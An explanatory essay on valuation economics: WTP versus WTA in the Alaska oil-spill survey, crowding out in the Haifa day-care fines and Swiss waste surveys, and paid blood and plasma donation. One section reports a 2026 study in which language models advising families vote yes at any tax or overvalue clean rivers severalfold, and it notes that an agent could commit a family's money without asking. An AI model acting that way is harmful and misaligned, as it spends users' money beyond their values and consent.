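Both the Alaska researchers and the panel thought that WTP was the wrong measure in principle. The public already had a clean Sound, so its loss was the smallest payment it would have accepted to give that up, or its willingness to accept (WTA). For ordinary goods the distinction hardly matters, because someone who loses a $20 kettle can replace it for $20. But Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that WTP and WTA can differ by any amount when a good has no close substitute, even for a perfectly rational person.

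To see how, suppose someone has $50,000 and gets utility of −50,000 ÷ m from spending m dollars on everything except the Sound. At $50,000 this utility is −1, and no amount of money can bring it above 0, so extra money can add at most one unit. If spoiling the Sound would cost this person L units of utility, then

WTP = 50,000 × L ÷ (1 + L)

WTA = 50,000 × L ÷ (1 − L)

| Utility lost | WTP to prevent it | WTA to permit it |
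|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $495 | $505 |
| 0.5 | $16,667 | $50,000 |
| 0.9 | $23,684 | $450,000 |
| 1 | $25,000 | no amount is enough |

A person's WTP can't exceed what they have, but their WTA has no limit. Someone in the last row would pay $25,000 to save the Sound and would refuse any sum to let it go. These answers are consistent, because nothing money can buy would make up for the loss to them.

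This explanation works best when the stakes are large. A rational person's WTA equals what they would pay for the same thing if they were already richer by that amount. In the second row, the person would demand $50,000, and would also pay $50,000 if they started with $100,000. So if a household would pay $30 for the escort ships but demand $60 to go without them, an extra $60 of income should raise its WTP by $30. In the Alaska data, households with 10 percent more income would pay about 3 percent more. At typical incomes, an extra $60 would then raise WTP by about two cents. Comparing different households is a crude way to estimate this effect, but two cents is far less than $30.

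Something else must therefore explain large gaps over small sums, and the usual candidate is that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. Horowitz reports in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* that WTA is usually well above WTP in experiments, including those that use coffee mugs, which are easy to replace.

Whatever causes the gap, choosing between WTP and WTA means deciding who holds the right, as in the earlier example of the polluted lake. If the public has a right to a clean Sound, Exxon must buy permission to pollute it, and the price is the public's WTA. In their 1992 report, Carson and colleagues held that the rights belonged to present and future generations of Americans, so that asking about WTP would understate the loss. The choice matters most to poor people, because their income limits how much they can pay but not how much compensation they can ask for.

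The researchers asked about willingness to pay (WTP) anyway, because people find questions about willingness to accept (WTA) implausible. Respondents don't think Prince William Sound is theirs to sell, and the NOAA panel feared that they would name unrealistically large sums. Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith find that most researchers are still reluctant to ask about WTA, even where it is the more reasonable question. The survey's figure is therefore a cautious estimate of WTP, which is not what the law was meant to compensate.

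### Citizens and consumers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks both questions are mistaken. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), Sagoff distinguishes what people want for themselves as consumers from what they think, as citizens, the community should do. The two can conflict within one person. Sagoff describes asking students about Disney's plan for a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have gone there to ski, and few would have visited it as wilderness, but nearly all thought it would be wrong to build the resort.

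If Sagoff is right, a survey about Prince William Sound mostly collects opinions about public policy. An opinion can be well or badly supported regardless of what its holder would pay for it. A court would not decide a trial by asking the jurors how much they would pay for a guilty verdict. Sagoff calls it a category mistake to treat such judgements as wants of a certain intensity.

Some of the Alaska respondents seem to have made judgements of this kind. About 18 percent volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the escort ships. They offered much less than others with similar characteristics, and adjusting for this objection raises the median from $30 to $37. If one of them votes no at $10, the vote is evidence of who they think is responsible, but it shows very little about how much they care about the Sound.

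Economists can answer, along the lines of Carson's defence, that a contingent valuation survey is an advisory ballot. Voters in real referendums also think as citizens, and most people still regard the result as informative. Citizens should also take cost into account, since someone who believes that the government ought to protect the Sound must still decide whether it should do so at $30 or $3,000 per household. If someone has thought carefully and would give up $30 for the escort ships, an economist can respect that trade-off without knowing the reasons for it.

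This is a strong reply if the question is whether to introduce the programme, but it is less convincing if somebody adds up the answers to measure harm. Suppose a spill would take away $20 worth of enjoyment from Ben and none from Ana, but Ana thinks it right to pay $20 to protect Ben. Adding their answers gives $40 of harm, even though Ana offered her $20 to prevent Ben's $20 loss. The survey was therefore better suited to policy than to the lawsuit it was commissioned for. The Coast Guard introduced a programme much like the one respondents voted on, and in 1992 an escort ship pushed away a tanker that was about 100 feet from the rocks.

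### Language models as household advisers

In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) put a similar ballot to six language models in September 2026. They took the questions from a published survey about water quality in three American river basins. Each model had to advise a family of four on whether to vote for a cleaner river if it meant paying a given tax every year for five years. They varied the annual tax from $20 to $3,000, the family's income from $35,000 to $200,000, and the size and location of the improvement. They collected 16,200 votes.

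Nobody knows the right answer to such a question, so Alexander and Kling borrowed the tests economists use on surveys. Support should fall as the tax rises. Recommended payments should rise with income, and if one plan includes everything in a smaller plan, the recommended payment for it should be at least as high. A person who fails these tests may be tired or confused, but an adviser who recommends paying less for the larger plan has made a mistake.

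Two of the older models failed the first test. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round, including at $3,000 a year for a family on $75,000. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 percent of the time at that price. But when the researchers asked Haiku for the most that a family on $100,000 should pay, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, but often recommended paying less to clean up a whole region than to clean up a single local watershed within it. Alexander and Kling had not yet tried swapping the order of "yes" and "no", so a tendency to agree could explain part of the pattern.

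Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest models, passed every one of these tests that the researchers could score. Their valuations were nonetheless far above those of the people in the original survey. The table gives some of them, in dollars a year for a family on $75,000:

| Improvement | People's mean | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level cleaner, local watershed | 316 | 1,155 | 1,623 |
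| One level cleaner, watershed elsewhere | 165 | 462 | 925 |
| Every local area at least Level 3 | 217 | 1,220 | 1,184 |
| Every local area at least Level 2 (cleaner) | 492 | 1,808 | 3,156 |

Across all nine improvements, Sonnet 5's figures average about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. Both models' figures also rise too steeply with income. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, a 1 percent rise in income raised the models' valuations by 1.0 to 2.2 percent, whereas surveys of people usually find well under 1 percent. Doubling a household's income would raise its WTP by about 22 percent in the Alaska survey, but by 100 to 360 percent at the models' rates. Adding up such advice across households would therefore give rich households even more influence than adding up households' own answers.

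Passing the tests shows that a model's answers are consistent with one another, which a very simple rule could also achieve. Suppose an adviser always recommends paying up to 2 percent of income for the Level 2 plan and 1.5 percent for the Level 3 plan, and halves both for a watershed elsewhere. For a family earning $75,000, the limits for the local plans are $1,500 and $1,125. This adviser passes because support falls as the tax rises, the better plan is worth more, and richer families pay more. An adviser that uses a fifth of those percentages also passes, but its limit for the same family's local Level 2 plan is $300 instead of $1,500. At least one of the advisers is badly wrong about any given family. Alexander and Kling accept that their tests cannot distinguish such a rule from actually weighing the scenario, and that the models may have learned from the published literature what economists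 expect.

Failing is more informative, because an adviser that supports a tax at every price can't be tracking any family's values. The comparison with human answers is less conclusive than it looks, because those answers come from a survey with the weaknesses Hausman describes, and the average covers watersheds of different sizes. But these problems alone are unlikely to explain a four- to sixfold gap. Sonnet 5 would vote yes more often than not on a one-level local improvement costing $1,000 a year. A family that valued the improvement at $316 a year would be $684 a year worse off if it followed that advice, and an AI agent acting on the same valuation could commit the money without asking.

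The researchers gave the models the family's size and income, but no information about whether it cared about rivers. No model could have inferred this family's willingness to pay from that prompt, even if its answers were coherent. The Alaska interviewers' method had faults, but they did ask the households whose values they wanted to know.

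## Fines for late parents at Israeli day-care centres

Economists who ask households about oil spills or clean rivers assume that naming a price does not change people's values. A 1998 experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini casts doubt on this. They arranged for day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, to fine parents who collected their children late, and lateness roughly doubled. The best-known explanation is crowding out, in which a payment or fine weakens an existing moral or social motive. If so, putting a price on lateness changed the attitudes that an observer would have wanted to measure.

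### What the fine did

The centres were private, had around 35 children each and closed at four in the afternoon. The contract that parents signed did not mention what would happen if they came late. If a parent was late, one of the teachers waited with the child as part of the job. Parents rarely arrived after half past four.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups at ten centres for four weeks. Six centres, chosen at random, then posted a notice that parents who came ten or more minutes late would be fined 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. At the time, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and a parking fine was 75 shekels. The late fine was flat, so a parent who was already ten minutes late paid no more for being another twenty minutes late. Parents paid it with their monthly bill, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had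 waited. After 12 weeks the centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

The table gives the average number of late pick-ups a week:

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 7.25 | 12.5 | 15.25 |
| Centre 2 | 5.25 | 12.2 | 13.25 |
| Centre 3 | 8.5 | 16.8 | 22 |
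| Centre 4 | 9 | 19.1 | 20.25 |
| Centre 5 | 11.75 | 24.6 | 29.5 |
| Centre 6 | 6.25 | 13.1 | 12 |
| Average of these six | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Average of the four without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The six centres averaged 19.5 late pick-ups in the last four weeks of the fine, so withdrawing it made almost no difference. The average in the middle column is lower because it also covers the first few weeks of the fine, when parents were still adjusting.

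Late pick-ups rose at all six centres that introduced a fine. While the fine was in place, Centre 1 had about five more a week and Centre 5 had about 13 more. The increases ranged from 72 percent at Centre 1 to 132 percent at Centre 2. Late pick-ups also varied widely among the four centres that never had a fine, where the first-month averages ran from about 5 to about 13 a week. From these results, a manager could reasonably have expected a small fine to increase late pick-ups, but could not have predicted by how much.

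### How far to trust ten centres

Ten centres is a small sample, and having 35 children at each doesn't make up for it, because parents at the same centre see the same notice and watch each other's behaviour. Still, the smallest increase at a fined centre (5.25 a week) was larger than the largest at an unfined one (0.75). There are 210 ways to choose six centres out of ten, and only one of them picks the six with the largest increases. Because the fines were assigned at random, the chance of this split would be 1 in 210 if the fine had no effect.

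The split was less clean in an earlier draft, in which Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) reported on 11 centres, seven of them with a fine. At the fined centre missing from the published article, the number of late parents hardly changed, averaging 6.25 a week before the fine, 6.3 during it and 5 afterwards. Gneezy and Rustichini explained in the article that the records from two of the original 12 centres were incomplete, but in the draft they had said this of only one. Leaving the centre out makes the effect look more uniform than it was, but the main result holds with it included. The average at fined centres still rises from 7.8 to 14.9, and only 2 of the 330 ways of choosing seven centres out of 11 would give an increase as large.

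Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment with changes that the economist Ariel Rubinstein had suggested. The managers agreed, for instance, that Rubinstein could telephone them to ask about the study. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* again used ten centres, six of which introduced a fine of 10 shekels. The centres' own association recommended either this fine or no fine. Lateness rose at the six centres and stayed level at the other four. When the fine ended, lateness at the six this time rose further, by more than chance would easily explain.

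The second study also recorded how often each family was late. Lateness increased more among families that had often been late before the fine. This would happen if every family's lateness roughly doubled, since a family that goes from four late days a month to eight adds more than one that goes from one to two. The finding suggests that the fine mostly made parents who already found four o'clock difficult less reluctant to be late, and did less to make punctual parents late. The write-up is a short note that does not give the size of the difference, so it can't support a much stronger conclusion.

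### When a small fine raises lateness

A simple model shows what has to be true for a fine to backfire. Let b be what the extra time is worth to a parent on a particular afternoon, and let m be the moral cost of being late, meaning the sum of money that would be as bad to lose as the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting. Without a fine, the parent is late when b is greater than m. Now suppose that once lateness has a price, its moral cost drops to a lower amount, m′. With a fine of f, the parent is late when

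b > m′ + f

The fine raises lateness if f is smaller than m − m′ and lowers it if f is larger. Suppose m is 25 shekels and m′ is 5. Without the fine, a parent who values staying to the end of a meeting at 20 shekels leaves early, because 20 is less than 25. With a fine of 10, f + m′ is 15, so the parent stays, but with a fine of 40 it is 45, so the parent leaves early again.

Suppose there are 8 late pick-ups a week at the start, and each extra 10 shekels of total cost halves that number.

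| | Moral cost | Fine | Total cost of being late | Late pick-ups a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fine | 25 | 0 | 25 | 8 |
| Small fine | 5 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| Break-even fine | 5 | 20 | 25 | 8 |
| Large fine | 5 | 40 | 45 | 2 |
| Fine withdrawn, moral cost stays low | 5 | 0 | 5 | 32 |
| Fine withdrawn, moral cost recovers | 25 | 0 | 25 | 8 |

These values are invented to reproduce the doubling in Haifa, so the match isn't evidence for the model. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They mention that few parents seem to be late at American day-care centres that charge large fees in proportion to the delay, though they had not collected data on this.

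The drop in moral cost must come from the existence of a price, not its size. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) shows why with a model in which the moral cost of a purchase falls by only a fraction of the fine, and only for buyers who know that the revenue goes back to people. If the fraction is 40 percent, a fine of 10 raises the price by 10 and lowers the moral cost by 4, so the total cost rises by 6. Under that assumption, no fine can backfire, and the paper acknowledges that its model cannot explain the day-care result.

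Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to a tiny price than to no price. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. They offered three groups an extra 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, and did not mention extra money to a fourth. The group offered 0.10 shekels did worse than all the others, including the group offered no extra money.

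The last two rows of the table show a problem for the model. If parents no longer feel guilty or pay a fine, lateness should double again to 32. If the guilt comes back, lateness should return to 8. In the first study it did neither, which in this model requires guilt to recover by exactly enough to replace the fine. The further rise in the second study fits a lasting change better. Parents may also have rearranged their working days around a later pick-up, and those who could use the extra time may have been using it already.

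### What the fine may have changed

The study became famous for the explanation that the fine turned an obligation into a purchase. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the waiting teacher as doing them a kindness, which they should not abuse, and that once the kindness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked. Critics of markets call this commodification, which means treating something as a good for sale when other norms used to govern it. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They concede that they now have three norms to explain three facts.

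Their other explanation doesn't involve morality. The contract didn't mention lateness, so a parent could worry that the manager would eventually do something drastic, such as refusing to keep the child. In the formal version, some managers can expel a child and others can only charge a fine. Parents don't know which kind they have, so they keep lateness low enough not to provoke either. A manager who announces a fine of 10 shekels reveals that nothing worse will follow. Withdrawing the fine doesn't bring back the parents' worry, so lateness stays high.

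The same arithmetic works for both explanations. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that being late will lead to trouble as bad as losing 500 shekels. The expected cost is 25 shekels. If the notice lowers that chance to 1 percent, the expected cost falls to 5 shekels, and the 10-shekel fine raises it to 15. These are the figures in the table, although this parent never feels guilty. Counting late pick-ups therefore can't separate the two explanations, and Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data refuted neither. The information explanation seems to fit the field data slightly better, because it accounts without extra assumptions for why lateness rose gradually over several weeks, as parents tested what they could get away with, and then stayed at the higher level.

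The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed that people do good partly to show others, or themselves, that they are good, and that a payment or fine makes their behaviour weaker evidence of this. Suppose that 60 of every 100 parents are considerate and always punctual, and that the other 40 are inconsiderate, though 20 of them come on time because it suits them. A teacher who sees a punctual parent can be 75 percent confident that the parent is considerate (60 out of 80). If a fine makes another 15 of the inconsiderate parents punctual, this falls to 63 percent (60 out of 95). Being on time now does less for a parent's reputation, so some considerate parents may stop making the effort. Lateness would rise overall only if they outnumbered the 15 parents whom the fine made punctual.

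Legal Planet's *when do economic incentives modify behavior* (2011) applies the idea to hybrid cars, which people might buy less often if buying one came to look like saving money rather than caring about the environment. The mechanism is more plausible for a car, which neighbours can see, than for collecting a child on time, which only a teacher notices. It also does not easily explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, when punctuality should have become a good signal again.

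Lateness may also have kept itself going. When one child is already waiting, a second adds almost no work for the teacher, so a parent who expects others to be late has less reason to hurry. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that a centre could then settle into either a punctual or a late pattern. A temporary fine might move it from one to the other, whichever explanation accounts for the initial change in parents' behaviour.

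### Testing the explanation elsewhere

In 2020 Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with online surveys, reported in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. They described a day-care centre like those in Haifa to workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less often with a fine, and returned to their original answers when the fine ended. A second survey, about reporting income for tax, showed the same pattern. Respondents also showed very little sign that the fine had weakened their social motives.

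This is a weak test of the field result, because such surveys mostly record how people predict they would behave. Gneezy and Rustichini call it extremely plausible that a fine would reduce lateness, and a respondent who shares that intuition will say so, whatever they would actually do. The surveys are better evidence against a general rule that fines backfire. They also show that people do not readily recognise crowding out in themselves, so an interviewer probably could not detect it by asking.

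In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), participants faced real consequences. Each accepted payment for doing a task, and anyone who then failed to do it kept the payment but left a partner with extra work. The contract set no fine for this, a low fine, or a fine proportional to the extra work, and any fine went to the partner. On average, participants did the task equally well under all three contracts.

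Kornhauser and colleagues separated participants by how much they cared about other people's outcomes and found two opposite reactions that the average had hidden. Adding a fine made those who cared more about others less likely to keep the contract, and made those who mainly cared about themselves more likely to keep it. In a further version, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so participants could no longer treat paying it as compensation. Those who cared about others then kept the contract more often than they did without a fine.

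This is the best evidence that turning an obligation into a purchase can weaken the obligation. The contract stated the penalty for a breach, so participants could learn little about hidden penalties from a fine. If a fine only conveyed information, it also should not matter who received the money. Splitting the participants leaves fewer people in each comparison, so the result for each group is less certain than the average. The Haifa fine falls between the two versions because the money went to the owner, who was party to the contract, and not to the teacher. If the laboratory result carries over to day-care centres, a centre that sent its late fees to a charity might have had fewer late parents.

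Crowding out also seems to need a strong existing motive. Promberger and Marteau (2013) reviewed research from psychology and economics in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* They found strong evidence that rewards can put people off simple tasks they already do willingly, such as puzzles and drawing, and some evidence of crowding out where one person's interests conflict with another's. They found none for health-related behaviour, including blood donation. Smokers paid to quit were more likely to do so while the payments lasted, and students paid to go to the gym still went more often than others after the payments stopped.

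The parents in Haifa had both features that Promberger and Marteau associate with crowding out. Their convenience conflicted with the teacher's, and they were already on time for about 95 percent of pick-ups before the fine, so the fine could reduce lateness only slightly but could increase it a lot.

### Nuclear waste in Switzerland

A payment can have the same effect as a fine. In 1997 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published surveys of Swiss residents about storing nuclear waste near their homes. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8 percent of 305 residents would accept a site when nobody mentioned money, but only 24.6 percent would when offered compensation. Among 206 residents in another survey, acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. The amount of compensation did not affect acceptance.

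These results contradict the usual logic of willingness to accept (WTA). Someone who would accept the waste site for nothing has a WTA of zero, and should also accept it for any positive payment. Offering compensation should therefore have raised acceptance above 50.8 percent or left it unchanged. An economist who asked only about paid offers would have found about a quarter of residents willing and predicted that even fewer would accept the site for free, when in fact about twice as many did.

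The surveys have weaknesses that the day-care study avoids. Nobody was going to receive waste or money because of their answer. Promberger and Marteau also note that the same residents answered with and without compensation. Someone who has just agreed out of civic duty and then hears an offer of money may take it as a bribe, or as a hint that the site is more dangerous than it sounded. The Alaska researchers suspected a similar problem when they asked people about a second price. Part of the fall in support may therefore come from asking twice. Randomly assigning each resident to hear one version of the question would have been safer. It is harder to dismiss the finding that larger offers did no better than smaller ones, although residents could have reacted that way either because they objected to being bribed or because they suspected danger.

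### What a payment leaves out

The extra lateness could pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, because a parent who was glad to pay the fine roughly covered the cost of the waiting. Parents rarely came more than half an hour late, and half an hour of a babysitter's time cost at most 10 shekels. But the owner got the money while the teacher lost the half hour, and nobody asked how much the teacher would have accepted to stay. The fines are therefore evidence of what the parents wanted, but not of how much the teachers lost.

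Payment of the fine is limited evidence even of what the parents value. In the model, a parent who pays the 10-shekel fine still feels guilt equivalent to 5 shekels, so the payment shows that the extra time is worth at least 15 shekels to them. It does not show that being late caused guilt equivalent to 25 shekels before the fine. An observer who used behaviour under the fine to estimate how much parents value consideration for teachers would get a fifth of the earlier figure.

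Which figure reflects what the parents really value depends on why the fine changed their behaviour. If they only learned from it that the manager was harmless, their values never changed, and the 25 shekels reflected their fear of the manager. If the fine led them to see the teacher's staying late as a service rather than a kindness, they did care about the teacher but stopped acting on that concern. A developer who wants an AI scheduling assistant to respect what parents value would need to know which of these happened, but the payment records are the same in both cases.

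This also weakens the remedy for ambiguous behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning, which is to observe the same person in two different environments. Weeks with and without a fine look like two such environments, but the remedy assumes that the person wants the same things in both, and the fine may have changed what parents wanted. A system that assumed parents' moral reluctance to be late stayed the same would have to conclude that they enjoy paying fines, because lateness doubled when the price rose by 10 shekels.

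Behaviour from before the fine would be more useful. A parent who spent 20 shekels on a taxi to arrive by four, when being late was still free, showed that punctuality was worth at least 20 shekels to them. The taxi fare is also a payment, and it doesn't show whether the parent was being considerate or was afraid of the manager, but the parent paid it before anyone had put a price on the teacher's time.

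## Paying for blood and plasma

Nearly thirty years before the Haifa experiment, Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, argued that money could spoil a far more important kindness, giving blood. *The Gift Relationship* (1970) compared Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, which relied mostly on paid donors. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument on tens of thousands of people. Meanwhile the trade in plasma, the liquid part of blood, has become a large industry that depends heavily on people who are short of money.

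### What Titmuss claimed

People who cite Titmuss usually have in mind the claims that paying for blood reduces the supply, makes the blood more likely to be infected, and takes away a way for strangers to care for one another.

Titmuss may not have claimed that paying donors reduces the quantity of blood donated. *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) says he argued only that commercial blood cost more per unit, because of waste and paperwork. *The blood feud* (Jaworski, 2025), a defence of paying plasma donors, reads him as predicting fewer donations too. Policy followed the stronger claim in 2009, when the World Health Organization endorsed a declaration that paid donation can undermine the supply from volunteers.

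The claim about quality rests on sellers' incentive to lie about their health. American doctors had reported that people who sold blood hid infections and drug addictions, since they could lose the fee by telling the truth, a reason to lie that volunteers don't have.

Titmuss's moral claim was that giving blood to strangers helps hold a society together, and that a market would take away people's freedom to give it. In 1972 Kenneth Arrow, the economist who later helped lead the NOAA panel on oil spill surveys, asked how a market could do that. If a country with volunteer donors also lets people sell blood, the market only adds an option, because anyone who likes giving can still give.

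The philosopher Peter Singer answered in 1973 that the option to sell blood changes the option to donate it. When nobody can buy blood, a donor gives a stranger something money could not have bought, but once a unit sells for $100, the donor saves somebody $100. Saving $100 matters a great deal to a poor patient and hardly at all to a rich one, although both need the blood equally.

Singer seems right that adding an option can change what an existing one means. The argument is weaker during a shortage, when one more donation may still save a patient whom money could not. It also doesn't show how many donors would notice the change and stop giving.

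### Whether rewards bring in more blood

Niza and colleagues looked for published experiments that randomly offered people either a reward for giving blood or nothing. They found seven, with 93,328 participants and rewards worth $3 to $15, and had usable data from five. The table gives their odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means the reward made no difference, and a higher one means it increased donation.

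| Reward | Experiments | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts (a T-shirt, a cholesterol test) | 2 | 0.99 (0.89–1.12) |
| Cash | 1 | 1.14 (0.63–2.07) |
| Vouchers | 2 | 2.13 (0.85–5.31) |
| All five | 5 | 1.22 (0.91–1.63) |

They concluded that rewards had no impact, and that Titmuss was therefore right to call them inefficient. The data support a weaker conclusion. If 10 in 100 people would give blood without a reward, the overall estimate implies that about 12 would with one, with an interval from 9 to 15. The difference between 9 and 15 would matter greatly to a blood service, so the pooled result mostly shows that five experiments were too few to tell whether rewards help.

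In the same year, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (2013). Of 19 rewards that researchers had studied in real blood drives, 18 increased donation, and more valuable rewards had larger effects. The rewards ranged from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work. Macis points out that the one reward that failed, a free cholesterol test, had been among the most popular when surveys asked donors what would motivate them.

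The two reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Niza and colleagues included only randomised experiments published by the end of 2011, while Lacetera and colleagues also used observational studies and newer trials. Lacetera and colleagues counted how many rewards worked, whereas Niza and colleagues averaged the size of the effect. An average across T-shirts and gift cards can hide that one works better than the other. The differences between the five experiments' results fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Chance is also an unlikely explanation for 18 of 19 rewards working, even if some of the rewards came from the same experiment.

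The measured effect of rewards also depends on where and when donations are counted. The largest study in both reviews covered about 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives, some of which advertised gift cards. Attendance rose at those drives, but according to the abstract Blattman reproduces in *Markets in bloody everything*, much of the increase came from donors who left neighbouring drives. If a drive gains 20 donors and 8 of them would have gone elsewhere, the region gains 12 donations. *Rewarding Altruism?* reports an experiment with nearly 100,000 people in which donations dipped just after the offer ended, because some donors had shifted their visits, but still rose overall.

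Small rewards therefore probably increase donation modestly, and there is little sign that they reduce it. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, a study in Argentina by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, found that only the more valuable rewards increased donation. But these experiments hardly test what Titmuss opposed. Lacetera and colleagues acknowledged, in an article quoted in the blog post *Money and Blood Donation* (2013), that the rewards were occasional, organisers presented them as gifts, and people received them for turning up, whether or not they gave blood.

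The form of a reward may matter. Niza and colleagues describe a survey of 467 donors in an Italian town, in which donors said they would stop giving blood if they got €10 in cash but not if they got a €10 voucher. Rewards can also go to someone else. *Matching-Gift Incentives and Blood Donation* (Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reports that blood donation rose by about 5 percent when organisers in Granada promised to match each attempt to give blood with a donation for children in poor countries, although the donors themselves earned nothing.

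### Whether paid blood is worse

Titmuss's claim about infection had stronger support. In the 1970s and 1980s, contaminated plasma products gave HIV and hepatitis C to many people with haemophilia. MacKay, Schiltz and Vandekerckhove (2024), in *Limited evidence, lasting decisions*, cite research that found higher infection rates in products from countries that paid donors. They also cite a study of Lithuania between 2013 and 2017, in which donations from paid donors more often carried signs of infection.

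The reward experiments found little evidence of this. In the Red Cross study, staff rejected 0.12 percent of donations at drives that advertised gift cards and 0.14 percent at the others. A Swiss study found no change in rejected donations when donors got a lottery ticket, but an increase when they got a cholesterol test. Both studies involved people who had given before, whereas Titmuss worried mostly about the newcomers whom money would attract. Rewarding people just for turning up also gives them no reason to lie about their health.

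The problem has largely gone away for medicines made from plasma because manufacturers now test each donation and then treat the plasma with heat, solvents and very fine filters that remove or inactivate viruses. Jaworski reports that in 2002 the European medicines regulator found no evidence that paying donors made properly treated products riskier. Whole blood doesn't get all of these treatments, so donors' honesty matters more for its safety, especially in countries with poor screening.

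### Paid plasma and unpaid blood

The United States now runs both systems. Most Americans who give whole blood receive at most a gift card or a T-shirt, according to AABB (2025), an association of blood banks. Plasma companies usually pay $30 to $70 a visit, and sometimes over $100. A machine returns the red cells to the donor, so people can give plasma up to twice a week. In 2019, just over 3 million Americans supplied about 70 percent of the world's plasma, according to *Plasma donations* (Hill, 2024).

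If payment drives out unpaid giving, blood donation should fall where paid plasma centres open. Jaworski and a colleague tested this in *The Introduction of Paid Plasma in Canada and the U.S* by comparing changes in blood donation in cities where a centre had opened with changes elsewhere, and found no fall. Jaworski's *Blood Feud* reports 80 to 100 extra blood donations for every 1,000 plasma donations in Canada, and 8 to 16 extra across 39 American cities.

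A tenfold difference between the two countries suggests that the method picks up something besides the effect of plasma centres, such as growth in donation that had already begun in some cities. The increases therefore deserve little weight. Still, a large fall in blood donations would probably have shown up, and none appeared in the Czech Republic either. Companies began buying plasma there in late 2006, and by 2010 plasma donations had increased sevenfold while blood donations held steady.

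The mix of donors can also change without showing up in the totals. A study that followed individual donors in Brno found that at first more people moved from the public blood service to the paying centre than the other way. By 2012 more were moving back to the public service, as young donors got steady jobs and came to prefer the tax benefits it offered. Texas Medicine's *Paying Plasma Centers Proliferate as Volunteer Blood Donors Dwindle* quotes a description of how a donor who can earn $500 a month from plasma might lose interest in a free T-shirt, but the doctors interviewed for the article could not say whether this was happening.

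MacKay and colleagues cite a German survey in which 77 percent of paid donors said they would stop donating if the payments ended. They conclude that payment is hard to reverse once introduced. That seems right as a warning to governments, but it doesn't show that payment destroyed anyone's generosity, since many of these people might never have donated without it. Donors who wanted to keep being paid also had a reason to say they would stop.

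Both sides have something at stake. Jaworski has received consulting fees from CSL Behring, which makes plasma medicines, and support for a research trip from Grifols, which runs plasma centres. MacKay and colleagues work for the Belgian Red Cross in Flanders, which collects blood from unpaid donors. The European Blood Alliance helped to fund their article.

The best evidence for paying is the size of the supply. The United States, Germany, Austria, Hungary and the Czech Republic are the only countries that collect enough plasma for their own patients, and all five allow payment. Many other countries ban payment and import medicines made from American plasma. But volunteers can supply more than sceptics tend to assume. *Voluntary non‐remunerated plasma collection in Denmark* reports that Denmark increased unpaid plasma donations by 167 percent between 2016 and 2025. The country now meets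 65 percent of its needs.

### What a price might spoil

None of this evidence settles Titmuss's moral claim, because a market could deliver plenty of clean blood and still damage something. Philosophers who object to commodification disagree about what the damage is.

Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. We use a commodity until something better comes along, but we receive a gift with gratitude, partly because of what it shows about the giver. Treating the gift as a commodity means valuing it in the wrong way, however high the price. Michael Sandel makes a related argument in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), using the example of a best man who buys his wedding speech online. The speech may move everyone to tears, but it would be worth less to the couple if they knew he had bought it. Sandel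 stresses that buying and selling would still corrupt such things even if everyone had the same income.

Debra Satz argues in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010) that a market becomes objectionable under certain conditions, such as when one side is desperate or people don't understand what they are agreeing to, and especially when the results can be very harmful. Her objection would be much weaker for plasma sales among well-informed people with comfortable incomes. Satz also gives another answer to Arrow, that the chance to sell a kidney can make life harder for debtors who want to keep theirs. In parts of India where many people had sold a kidney, moneylenders reportedly began to treat kidneys as collateral.

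In *Contested Commodities* (1996), Margaret Jane Radin argues that some things, such as our bodies and relationships, are so much a part of who we are that describing them as separable goods with a price gives us a poorer idea of personhood. She also recognises a double bind. Allowing a desperate person to sell may harm their dignity, but forbidding the sale denies them money they need and leaves them just as poor.

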